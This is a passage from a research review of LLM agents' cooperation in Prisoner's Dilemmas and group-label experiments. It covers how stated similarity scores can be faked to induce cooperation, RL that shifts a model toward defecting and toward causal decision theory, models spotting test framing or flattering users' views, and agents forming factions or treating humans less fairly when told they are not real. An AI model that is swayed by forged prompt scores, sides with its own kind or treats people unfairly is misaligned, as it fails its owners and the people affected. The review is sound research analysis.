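A similarity score gives a player a reason to cooperate only if it predicts the partner's move. To test whether five of the models would check this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score came from. The sources included tests of moral judgment, personality, expert knowledge, reasoning about Newcomb's problem, and play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two others, coin tosses and die rolls, were deliberately irrelevant.

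The source of the similarity score made little difference to how much the models cooperated, even though the prompt encouraged them to consider its relevance. Gemini and Haiku cooperated because coin tosses matched. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized the random sources as noise, but they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. GPT 5.4 mini continued to defect. Naming a source also removed Haiku's drop in cooperation above 80% similarity. Its cooperation now rose with similarity and was generally high from 60% upwards, so the earlier prompt probably caused the peak.

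People can make the same mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful towards strangers who seemed to share their birthday. But with a language model, anyone who can write a high score into the prompt may be able to induce cooperation, so an impostor could fake the score as they could an ordinary label.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and included them in the games those models played. One method compared the answers two models gave to the same 150 questions. In the other, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning and rated how similar the partner was to itself, without seeing its own answers or being told that the rating would later appear in a game. The table gives the average payoff, which is 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

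| Source of the score | Payoff with measured agreement | Payoff with the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The gap between measured similarity and the models' own ratings was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge. The models' answers differed so much that the measured scores led to almost universal defection, yet the models rated each other as highly similar and cooperated most of the time. Their ratings fell when they saw only their partners' answers, without the reasoning. The high ratings may not be simple errors, because two models can reason in the same style and still answer a hard question differently. But a player cannot infer from a shared style what its partner will do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

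GPT 5.4 mini defected at every stated similarity, yet it scored as highly similar to the others under both methods on most of the tests. Suppose that four other models cooperate with everyone because of such scores, GPT 5.4 mini always defects, and every model plays every model, including itself. The cooperators average 1.6 points and GPT 5.4 mini averages 2.6. The overall average is 1.8, which equals the highest that Kundu and colleagues observed under any method. Selfish owners would choose GPT 5.4 mini, and cooperation would then disappear unless the scores began to reflect how each model plays.

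### Correlated strangers and imperfect copies

When a model cooperates with a copy of itself, it may be favouring its own kind or expecting the copy to make the same choice. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pool. The models changed how much they contributed when the prompt identified the other player by name as the same model, rather than as another AI agent. Either explanation could account for this change.

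Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of identity from that of correlation. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and varied whether the other player was a copy and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choice was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Za and colleagues conclude that when models appear to recognise themselves, they cooperate because they infer that the choices are correlated, not because the other player is a copy.

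This is some of the clearest evidence for dependence in the research on group cooperation. A model that cared about its own kind or followed a norm of helping copies should have treated the copy better than the stranger. In experiments with people, by contrast, the effect of the partner's group is nearly always mixed with the effects of affection, reputation and expectations. The result also implies that a model may cooperate with outsiders who reason as it does. But the prompt told these models about the correlation. A deployed agent that learns only its partner's name would have to work out for itself how far their choices depend on each other.

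Even exact copies of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because models usually choose each word partly at random. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on training a model against its own samples, explains that if a model knows exactly how often it cooperates in such games, its choice gives no further evidence about its copy's choice, so evidential decision theory recommends defecting.

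If the model is uncertain about its own rate, the dependence is the variance of its probability distribution over the rate, divided by the variance of a single move. For a model that assigns equal probability to every rate, this is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or 1/3, which is the same value that Neal's formula gives for two people and is too low to justify cooperation. The dependence is well above 1/2 only if the model splits most of its probability between rates near 0% and rates near 100%. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to justify cooperation between two copies, even for an evidential reasoner.

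### Training a model against its own samples

The same research note describes how reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high scores, can teach a model to defect against copies of itself. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 one-shot dilemmas in which the other player was another instance of the model reading the same prompt. In one, two market vendors each chose whether to hold their price or slash it. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2, or 10 in some versions, and the cooperator lost 1.

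For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15. They then made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely. The table shows the grades in a very large group, with 2 as the payoff for a lone defector.

| Share of answers that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Average grade |
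|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, so every round of training that contains both moves favours defection. This would improve the model's play against a fixed set of opponents, but its opponents are its own answers, which also become less cooperative, so the average grade falls towards zero.

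This is what happens in a population model without assortment. All 16 answers come from the same weights, but a cooperating answer meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defecting one does, because it cannot meet itself. In a group of 16, this widens defection's advantage from 1 point to about 1.13. Like causal decision theory, the grading compares two moves while holding the other players' moves fixed. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a broad class of reinforcement learners can settle only on policies that are acceptable under causal decision theory in situations like this.

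After 70 training steps, Kimi had learned to defect. Its answers to questions about decision theory had also changed, although none of the training prompts mentioned the subject. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as the original had. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, the trained model agreed 18 times and the original never did.

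The researchers also used 130 questions from a set by Oesterheld and colleagues, which is used to test whether a model's answers agree with evidential theory, causal theory, both or neither. Training moved 24 answers from evidential to causal theory and 2 in the other direction. Of the 24, 3 were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, so the change had spread well beyond the training games. On one question that the researchers asked about 1,000 times before and after training, the share of causal answers rose from 11.8% to only 25.4%.

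The study did not include opponents from another tribe, so it is unknown whether training against a mixture of copies and other models would teach a model to cooperate only with copies. The researchers mention that they could have graded each answer against a different group of answers, but they did not try it. That group would also have come from Kimi, and defectors would still have come out ahead because they would have faced the same opponents as cooperators.

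If training instead credited both players with the pair's total payoff, it would favour cooperation, because two cooperators would earn more together than any other pair. Developers who train teams of agents on shared tasks have an obvious reason to assign credit this way. One reader of the note suggested that competition between model families might also help, since families whose members cooperate would earn more and spread. This would add the assortment that was missing from Kimi's training, but nobody in the study tested it.

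The researchers chose a simple environment to make the effect easy to observe. They think commercial models are very unlikely to train on anything so close to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin. In more realistic settings the pressure might be weaker, though the total amount of training could be much larger.

### What stronger models favour

Despite this pressure, more capable models have so far favoured causal decision theory less. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported the trend with their question set. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, also found that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT" (evidential decision theory). When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, both named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. An agent following this theory chooses as though it were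 setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so it cooperates with an exact copy.

One of the question set's developers thinks the trend suggests that AI companies are not yet doing much of the kind of training that changed Kimi. The models' opinions could also come from their training texts, or from a guess about what the user wants to hear. A reader of the Kimi note observed that people who bring up functional decision theory tend to support it, so a model might favour it when talking to them.

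Some of the questions also measure attitude poorly. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will make an agent favour causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times it was asked whether the assistant must warn her. The scoring counts this as support for causal decision theory, but a committed evidential decision theorist could give the same answer. Such questions make the model's support for evidential decision theory look weaker than it is.

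A model's stated preference for a theory that recommends cooperating with copies is weak evidence that it would cooperate with them. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour on nine tests, and their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about capable AI agents in general, so the predictions did not depend on special knowledge of themselves.

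### From prompts to deployed agents

Prompted games can show what changes a model's choice. Researchers can repeat a prompt and change only the number that says how similar the players are, so they know that the stated similarity caused Gemini or DeepSeek to cooperate. The cooperation rates in these games may not hold for deployed agents, because the rates depend on details that vary from one deployment to the next.

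Repeating the game can change how often a model cooperates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on repeated games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash, which defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single games, cooperated 56.8% of the time. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that final round, so models do not always defect when the future does not matter.

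Cooperation also depends on the version of the model. Affonso found that it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. A company that replaced its agent with a newer version from the same developer could see the agent's behaviour reverse. Kundu and colleagues mostly tested inexpensive models, so the switching points they found may not hold for the larger models that companies use for difficult negotiations.

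*More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games varied with the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after an instruction to be selfish than after an instruction to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after the cooperative instruction. Kundu and colleagues found no such effect of scale, but they only made the payoffs larger.

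A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. In one answer from before its training, Kimi called the vendors' dilemma a case for superrationality and said that many similar puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy." The wording of the problem had suggested the expected answer. A purchasing agent dealing with a supplier's agent would probably get no such hint, and its owner might instruct it to get the lowest price.

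Some of this variation is predictable. Za and colleagues used 5 to 10 test scenarios to forecast how a model would behave in others, and their method explained about half of the variation on average. But they found that the same instruction to be rational pushed different model families in opposite directions, so a forecast for one family may not apply to another.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde plans to extend the comparison to longer interactions with incomplete information, and to agents that try to deceive each other. Meulemans and colleagues have already tested language-model agents that infer similarity from past play instead of reading it in the prompt. That is closer to what a deployed agent would face, since no trusted party currently gives agents a similarity score. Often an agent will know only its partner's name or developer.

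## Language models given group labels

An agent that knows only its partner's developer has a group label but does not know how similar its partner's decisions are to its own. Researchers have tested how language models respond to such labels by telling agents which group everyone belongs to and recording whom they side with. They can separate the effect of a label from that of real similarity by shuffling the labels or using arbitrary ones.

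### Factions by model family

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents a shared goal. The agents ran on models from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. In one game, the group succeeded if at least three quarters of the agents voted for the same leader within 20 rounds. In the other, agents voted to remove each other, and two thirds had to agree on each removal. The group succeeded once it had shrunk to the original size of its smallest model family.

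Neither game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent gains nothing by failing to cooperate. The games test whether labels interfere with coordination, but they can't show whether a label would make an agent give anything up.

Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true ones, and some saw names that the researchers had shuffled so that every agent had a false label. The researchers linked two agents whenever one messaged the other and the recipient voted the same way in the next round. They looked for clusters in this network and scored how well the clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

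| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Electing a leader | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Factions appeared in all 24 settings with labels and in none of the 12 without, with 50 runs per setting. When the labels were false, the factions followed the false labels. In two of those settings the factions also matched the true families, but only because the labels overlapped with them. With families of four, three and two, giving every agent a false label means giving all the members of one family the same label.

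Factions also formed when the researchers replaced family names such as Qwen and Gemma with colours such as teal and coral, so the agents did not need opinions about the families to take sides. With nine agents, equal families and shuffled colours, the score in the removal game reached 0.95.

A model's real family made little difference, partly because models usually failed to identify it. When asked which family they belonged to, models without labels answered correctly 35% of the time, and models with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers. The families differed in style, and each model assigned slightly higher probability to messages from its own family, with or without labels. But when the labels were false, agents were inclined to adopt the votes of agents who shared their label, whatever their real family.

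The factions hurt the groups' performance. On average, labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, and groups with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that a model generates). The averages for success and rounds exclude the removal game with 25 agents, in which 8 of 100 groups without labels succeeded and no group with labels did. In another test, groups elected a leader whose answer to a hard science question counted for everyone. With nine agents, true labels lowered the success rate from 82% to 75%.

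These factions may have formed for reasons other than loyalty. An agent choosing among candidates it knows nothing about needs some basis for its choice, and a shared name provides one. If each family settles on its own candidate, the group deadlocks. In one election, a Qwen agent wrote of "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front." The removal game may have further encouraged factions, since a group could win by removing everyone outside a single family. That could explain why factions were so much stronger in that game.

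### Favouring a group when it costs something

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents favour their group when they could keep the points for themselves. Each society had eight agents running on the same model, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent saw a log of what it had given and received and which groups were involved. Each agent then made a series of one-shot choices. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus those it gave to the outsider.

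The agent has to give away all ten points in the costless version but can keep any number of them in the costly version. Chen found that every published minimal-group study of language models had used the costless version, as Tajfel did with people.

Chen ran both versions on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. The table shows six of the 18. The effect of the label is the favouritism it produces in agents with no history, and the effect of history is how much ten rounds of play add to that favouritism.

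| Model | Label, costless | Label, costly | History, costless | History, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a substantial label effect when agents could not keep points. Their median effect was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. History added little favouritism in the first version, where many agents already gave nearly everything to their own group, but it became the main source of favouritism in the second.

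The label effect fell partly because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide. This does not explain the whole fall for GPT-4.1 mini, which kept about four. If it had divided the remaining six in the same proportions as before, its label effect would have been about 3.7 points, but it was under 3. The change in points kept also exaggerates the effect of history, because most models kept far fewer points once they had a history and so had more to give to their group.

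The costless task is also unreliable in other ways. The original prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of choices that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes refused to divide points between groups. In one version it refused 24% of the time, but only about 2% when the researchers gave it a personality to play. When it did answer, its favouritism was modest.

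The effect of history grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off. It also extended to strangers who carried a group label but had never played. To test whether agents were responding to groups or to remembered individuals, Chen gave familiar players new names. The new names made no difference on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models when the group labels stayed visible, but when Chen also hid the labels, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15. Agents can therefore favour their group without recognizing individual players, but only if they can see the group labels.

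These results are more robust to wording in the stronger models. The history effect on GPT-4.1 mini disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, but on nine stronger models it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings.

### Histories with a scripted norm

Ten rounds of live play mix what an agent did, what others did and how particular individuals treated it. Chen separated these by writing the histories instead of using live play. Agents were not shown the candidates' groups when choosing, but could find them in the history. In the table, positive numbers mean that the agent favoured its own group.

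| Scripted history | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's group favours the other group | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Groups favour themselves, but this member was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 |

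After a history of even splits, favouritism fell close to zero in every model. When agents read that their own group had favoured the other group, all 18 models favoured the other group too. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group should have kept favouring it.

In the last row, the group's habit conflicts with the records of two individuals. Eleven of the OpenAI models, including all the stronger ones, sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their own group.

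GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all split their points evenly after live play, but for different reasons. Astra split evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Every agent in its society began that way, so even splits were the only custom it encountered. When Chen gave it a history in which groups favoured their own members, it favoured its group by 5.6 points, and Sonnet responded in much the same way. Opus copied generosity towards outsiders but showed little favouritism even when that was the custom. A developer who tested Astra only among copies of itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it would stay impartial among agents who favour their own groups.

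Chen also tested whether norms explained how agents reacted to betrayal. In one script, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. Afterwards the two either apologized or returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Fifteen neutral rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its group by 2.3 points if nothing had happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. An agent that takes its cue from the group should respond most to the reprimand, because it came from the rest of the group, and the reprimand had the largest effect on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

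One of Chen's predictions was that agents would become more generous to the whole group after a member won a prize and shared it, but they hardly changed how they treated other members. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour. That is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Del Giudice and colleagues conclude that a label alone splits a group, while Chen concludes that a label has little effect without a history. Their conclusions differ mostly because they gave agents different tasks.

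| | Del Giudice and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Agree on a vote | Divide ten points |
| Private cost of siding with one's group | None | None in one version, lost points in the other |
| Cost to everyone | The group may fail | None, since there are always ten points |
| Models in each group | Several families | One model |
| Behaviour measured | Up to 30 rounds of votes and messages | Single choices, with and without a history |

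Agents lose nothing by casting a vote, so the voting games resemble Chen's version in which choices carried no loss, where labels also had a large effect. But factions made all the agents in the voting games more likely to fail at their only goal. Chen's result therefore doesn't imply that labels are harmless whenever something is at stake. They may be harmless only when the agent making the choice bears the loss itself, at the moment it chooses.

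The voting games also gave agents time to build a history. A slight preference for candidates with the same label in the first few rounds would show up in messages and votes, where other agents could copy it. If so, the label starts the division and the observed behaviour deepens it. Neither study tests this directly, but Del Giudice and colleagues could do so by starting some groups with a scripted record of agents voting across family lines. If Chen is right, that record should weaken the factions even though the labels remain visible.

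The two studies also used different models. Nobody has tested Astra, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 in the voting games, and a group of agents that start out even-handed might never divide.

### Wrong answers from members, outsiders and humans

Labels also affect whose answers a model adopts. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions that had one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

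| Kind of group | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| True model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Arbitrary colour labels made models distrust outsiders at least as much as real differences in model family did. Models followed a human majority only slightly less often than an unlabelled one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

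The model followed a wrong majority from its own group more often when one outsider gave the right answer (21.4% of the time) than when nobody contradicted the majority (16.7%). In classic experiments with people, by contrast, a single dissenter makes it much easier to resist the majority.

Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. However, the agents in the voting games wrote long chains of reasoning and still formed factions, so labels can matter even outside quick judgments. Reasoning can help an agent check a fact, but it is less useful for choosing between candidates when neither is correct.

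*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models treat human outsiders differently from AI ones. It assigned 64 agents to arbitrary groups and had them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others. In one set of choices, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 4 gave 15 to a member of the agent's own group and 9 to an outsider. The average choice was 4.2 when the other group also consisted of AI agents, and 6.7, close to an equal split, when the agents were told that the outsiders were human.

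The agents were less fair when Wang and colleagues planted notes in their memory suggesting that the others were not really human, and the average fell to 3.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned a norm of fairness that applies only while they believe they are dealing with a human. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to people, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human.

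Wang and colleagues' agents treated humans as an out-group only after someone had undermined the agents' belief that the humans were real, despite what the paper's title suggests. The task never required the agents to give anything up, so their bias against humans and their fairness to them are equally uncertain. Chen's results suggest the bias could be much smaller if the agents could keep points.

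### Team competition in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. It tests the theory that, among people, repeated play and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation only in combination.

Six agents running on the same model played repeated games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labeled the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid biasing the agents towards either one. In the first condition, there were no teams and each agent tried to maximize its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the higher total, and agents played only against the other team. In the third, agents played everyone and aimed for both a high personal score and a high team score. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with first-round rates in brackets.

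| Model | Repeated play | Team competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Competition alone did not make Qwen3 more cooperative, and it made Phi-4 less so. Both cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with team-mates. Cogito did not fit the theory and treated the two teams similarly. It also did worst on questions about the game, so it may not have understood what the teams meant.

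The instructions explain much of this pattern. When two team-mates both cooperate, their team gains 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent whose goal is a high team score should therefore always cooperate with team-mates, like the tribal altruists in Han and colleagues' model. The competition-only condition had no matches between team-mates, so its agents never had this reason to cooperate.

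The prompt hid the opponent's team until the second round. In the combined condition, the team goal still gave an agent some reason to cooperate in the first round, because two of its five possible opponents were team-mates. Agents in the other two conditions did not have this reason.

The tournament is more informative about shared origin. All six agents had the same weights, so agents on opposing teams were as much copies of each other as team-mates were. Qwen3 and Phi-4 still cooperated less with the other team, so sharing a model did not prevent a split between teams with different goals.

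### Types of agent in a game without labels

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report that "tribes" emerged among agents that had no labels. Three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as power or bandwidth. Agents were rewarded for requesting only if total requests stayed within capacity, and for holding back only if they exceeded it. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know who the others were.

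With four agents and a capacity of two, agents that tossed coins would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not be the cause of the gap.

A statistical procedure sorted 154 agents into the three tribes by their behaviour. Of these agents, 48% requested almost constantly, 27% requested often but with more success, and 25% mostly held back. An agent could not tell which others belonged to its tribe, so it could not have favoured them. The prompts partly created these differences in behaviour. Agents whose prompts described them as cautious mostly held back, while about three quarters of those described as optimistic requested almost constantly.

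Mori and Johnson suggest that the models overloaded the system because they reasoned alike and so made the same choice at the same time. Such correlation would be harmful here, because agents do best when some request and others hold back, but it cannot be the whole explanation. An overload needs at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5% of rounds require an average of at least 2.2 requests per round, which is more than the capacity. The agents must therefore have made too many requests, whether or not their choices were correlated.

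The games with three agents and a capacity of one support this. When all three were optimists, they overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, although the variations in their requests were nearly uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each made a request 80% of the time would overload it about as often. A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), added tribal behaviour through a separate layer of software. It does not show whether agents would form groups just by interacting.

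### Copied norms, reputation or dependence

The best explanation for Chen's results is that the agents copied their group's norms. They favoured their own group, treated everyone equally or favoured outsiders, depending on what they had seen their group do. If they had been acting out of care for fellow members, their behaviour would not have reversed so easily.

Reciprocity is harder to rule out. An agent whose group favours outsiders will probably have received little from its members, so it might give them little in return. Yamagishi's theory that people treat a group as a place where favours circulate also fits much of the evidence, including the favouritism towards strangers who share the group's label. An agent would learn from a history of members helping each other that they exchange favours.

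To help separate these explanations, Chen took the history in which groups favour themselves and showed agents either only their own past choices or only everyone else's. GPT-5.6 Terra still favoured its group by 6.3 points when it saw only its own choices, although it had no evidence that anyone had been kind to it. This looks more like copying than repayment. GPT-6 Astra favoured its group by 0.2 points after seeing only its own choices and by 5.0 after seeing only other agents' choices, which either explanation could account for.

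Concern for reputation would be easier to test with Yamagishi's method, which hides the giver's group from the recipient. Hiding it should make little difference to agents that are only following a custom.

Dependence between choices explains very little here. Chen's recipients make no choice for the agent to predict. The agent also loses exactly as much as the recipient gains, so even an agent certain of being matched would gain nothing by giving. In the voting games, an agent has a reason to vote for the candidate it expects others to support, whether or not their votes depend on its own.

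The false family names in those games are not conclusive on their own, because an agent that believed its label might have expected others with that label to reason as it did. The colours are better evidence because teal and coral imply nothing about how an agent makes decisions, yet they divided the groups too. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) groups agents by how similar their assigned personas are, which might imply more about how they make decisions, but a persona also comes from the prompt and does not reflect shared weights or training.

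The agents in these studies had only labels and past behaviour to go on, not a stated correlation, so the results don't conflict with Za and colleagues' finding about correlated strangers. To compare the two influences, a researcher could add colour labels to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and state the same correlation for every partner. If agents still cooperated more with partners of their own colour, the correlation could not explain the difference.

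## How alike deployed AI systems are, and how they have acted together

An agent's choice is evidence about its partner's only if the two make decisions in similar ways. In the experiments on language models, the prompt usually included a similarity score or label. Other researchers have measured how similar existing models are, and a few have studied how similar systems behaved when they interacted outside an experiment.

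### Shared mistakes and shared metaphors

Two accurate models will agree on most test questions because both answer them correctly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were picked at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the figures were 42% and 13%.

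Shared origin accounts for some of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

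However, more agreement on wrong answers than random picking would produce is weak evidence that models share an origin. Test writers include wrong answers that look right, and two unrelated models could easily choose the same one. In that case the question accounts for much of the correlation, as tribe membership did in the example of two tribes. The extra agreement between models from the same company is better evidence, because all the models faced the same questions.

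*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar in meaning 25 models' responses were to 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each model responded to each request 50 times. Responses from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

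Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request score as similar partly because they share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real likeness remains, but we can't tell whether it is unusual without human answers to the same requests. In one clear case of likeness, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the responses compared it to a river.

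### When matching pays and when differing pays

Models may give the same answer by default or because they adjust their answers to match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and others for giving a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

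| Pair | No reward for either | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the likeness in the first column primary monoculture, because it appears without any incentive. They call the adjustment in the other two columns strategic monoculture, because the models become more alike or less alike when rewarded for it. For example, when asked for a positive number, the models answered "1" 6% of the time when nothing depended on matching and 79% of the time when matching was rewarded.

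The models were much worse at giving different answers. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when only different answers earned a reward. The models usually reasoned in writing that they should pick something obscure, but two copies can easily pick the same obscure answer. They could produce enough alternatives to differ more often. When most of the same models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time.

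Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect, raising agreement by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowering it by 2 points when differing was rewarded. This is compatible with the strong effect of similarity scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating requires a sacrifice. In the matching games, two models with the same habits will match without thinking about each other, and neither has to give anything up. Good coordination in these games therefore doesn't imply that models will cooperate when doing so requires a sacrifice.

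### From matching answers to dependent choices

Two agents, like two people, can often make the same move even when their choices are independent, so the match rate alone doesn't show whether their choices are dependent. Two agents that independently defect in 95% of their negotiations will match 90.5% of the time. If two other agents each cooperate half the time and also match 90.5% of the time, a cooperator's partner cooperates 90.5% of the time and a defector's partner 9.5% of the time. The difference, 0.81, is the dependence between their choices.

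Tests also hold constant much of what varies in deployment, since every model on a leaderboard answers the same questions. Two deployed agents with the same weights may have different instructions, tools and records of past dealings, and they may act for owners with opposing goals, such as a buyer and a seller. Ballestero and colleagues tested a mild version of this variation by giving each model a persona with an age, occupation and education, and agreement fell in all three versions of the task. An instruction to drive a hard bargain bears much more directly on cooperation than an invented occupation does.

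GPT 5.4 mini resembled the cooperative models on Kundu and colleagues' tests but still defected, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were when they rated themselves. To measure the dependence between two agents' choices, researchers would have to put both agents, configured as their owners had them, through the same kind of dilemma many times.

### A message board with 1,200 agents

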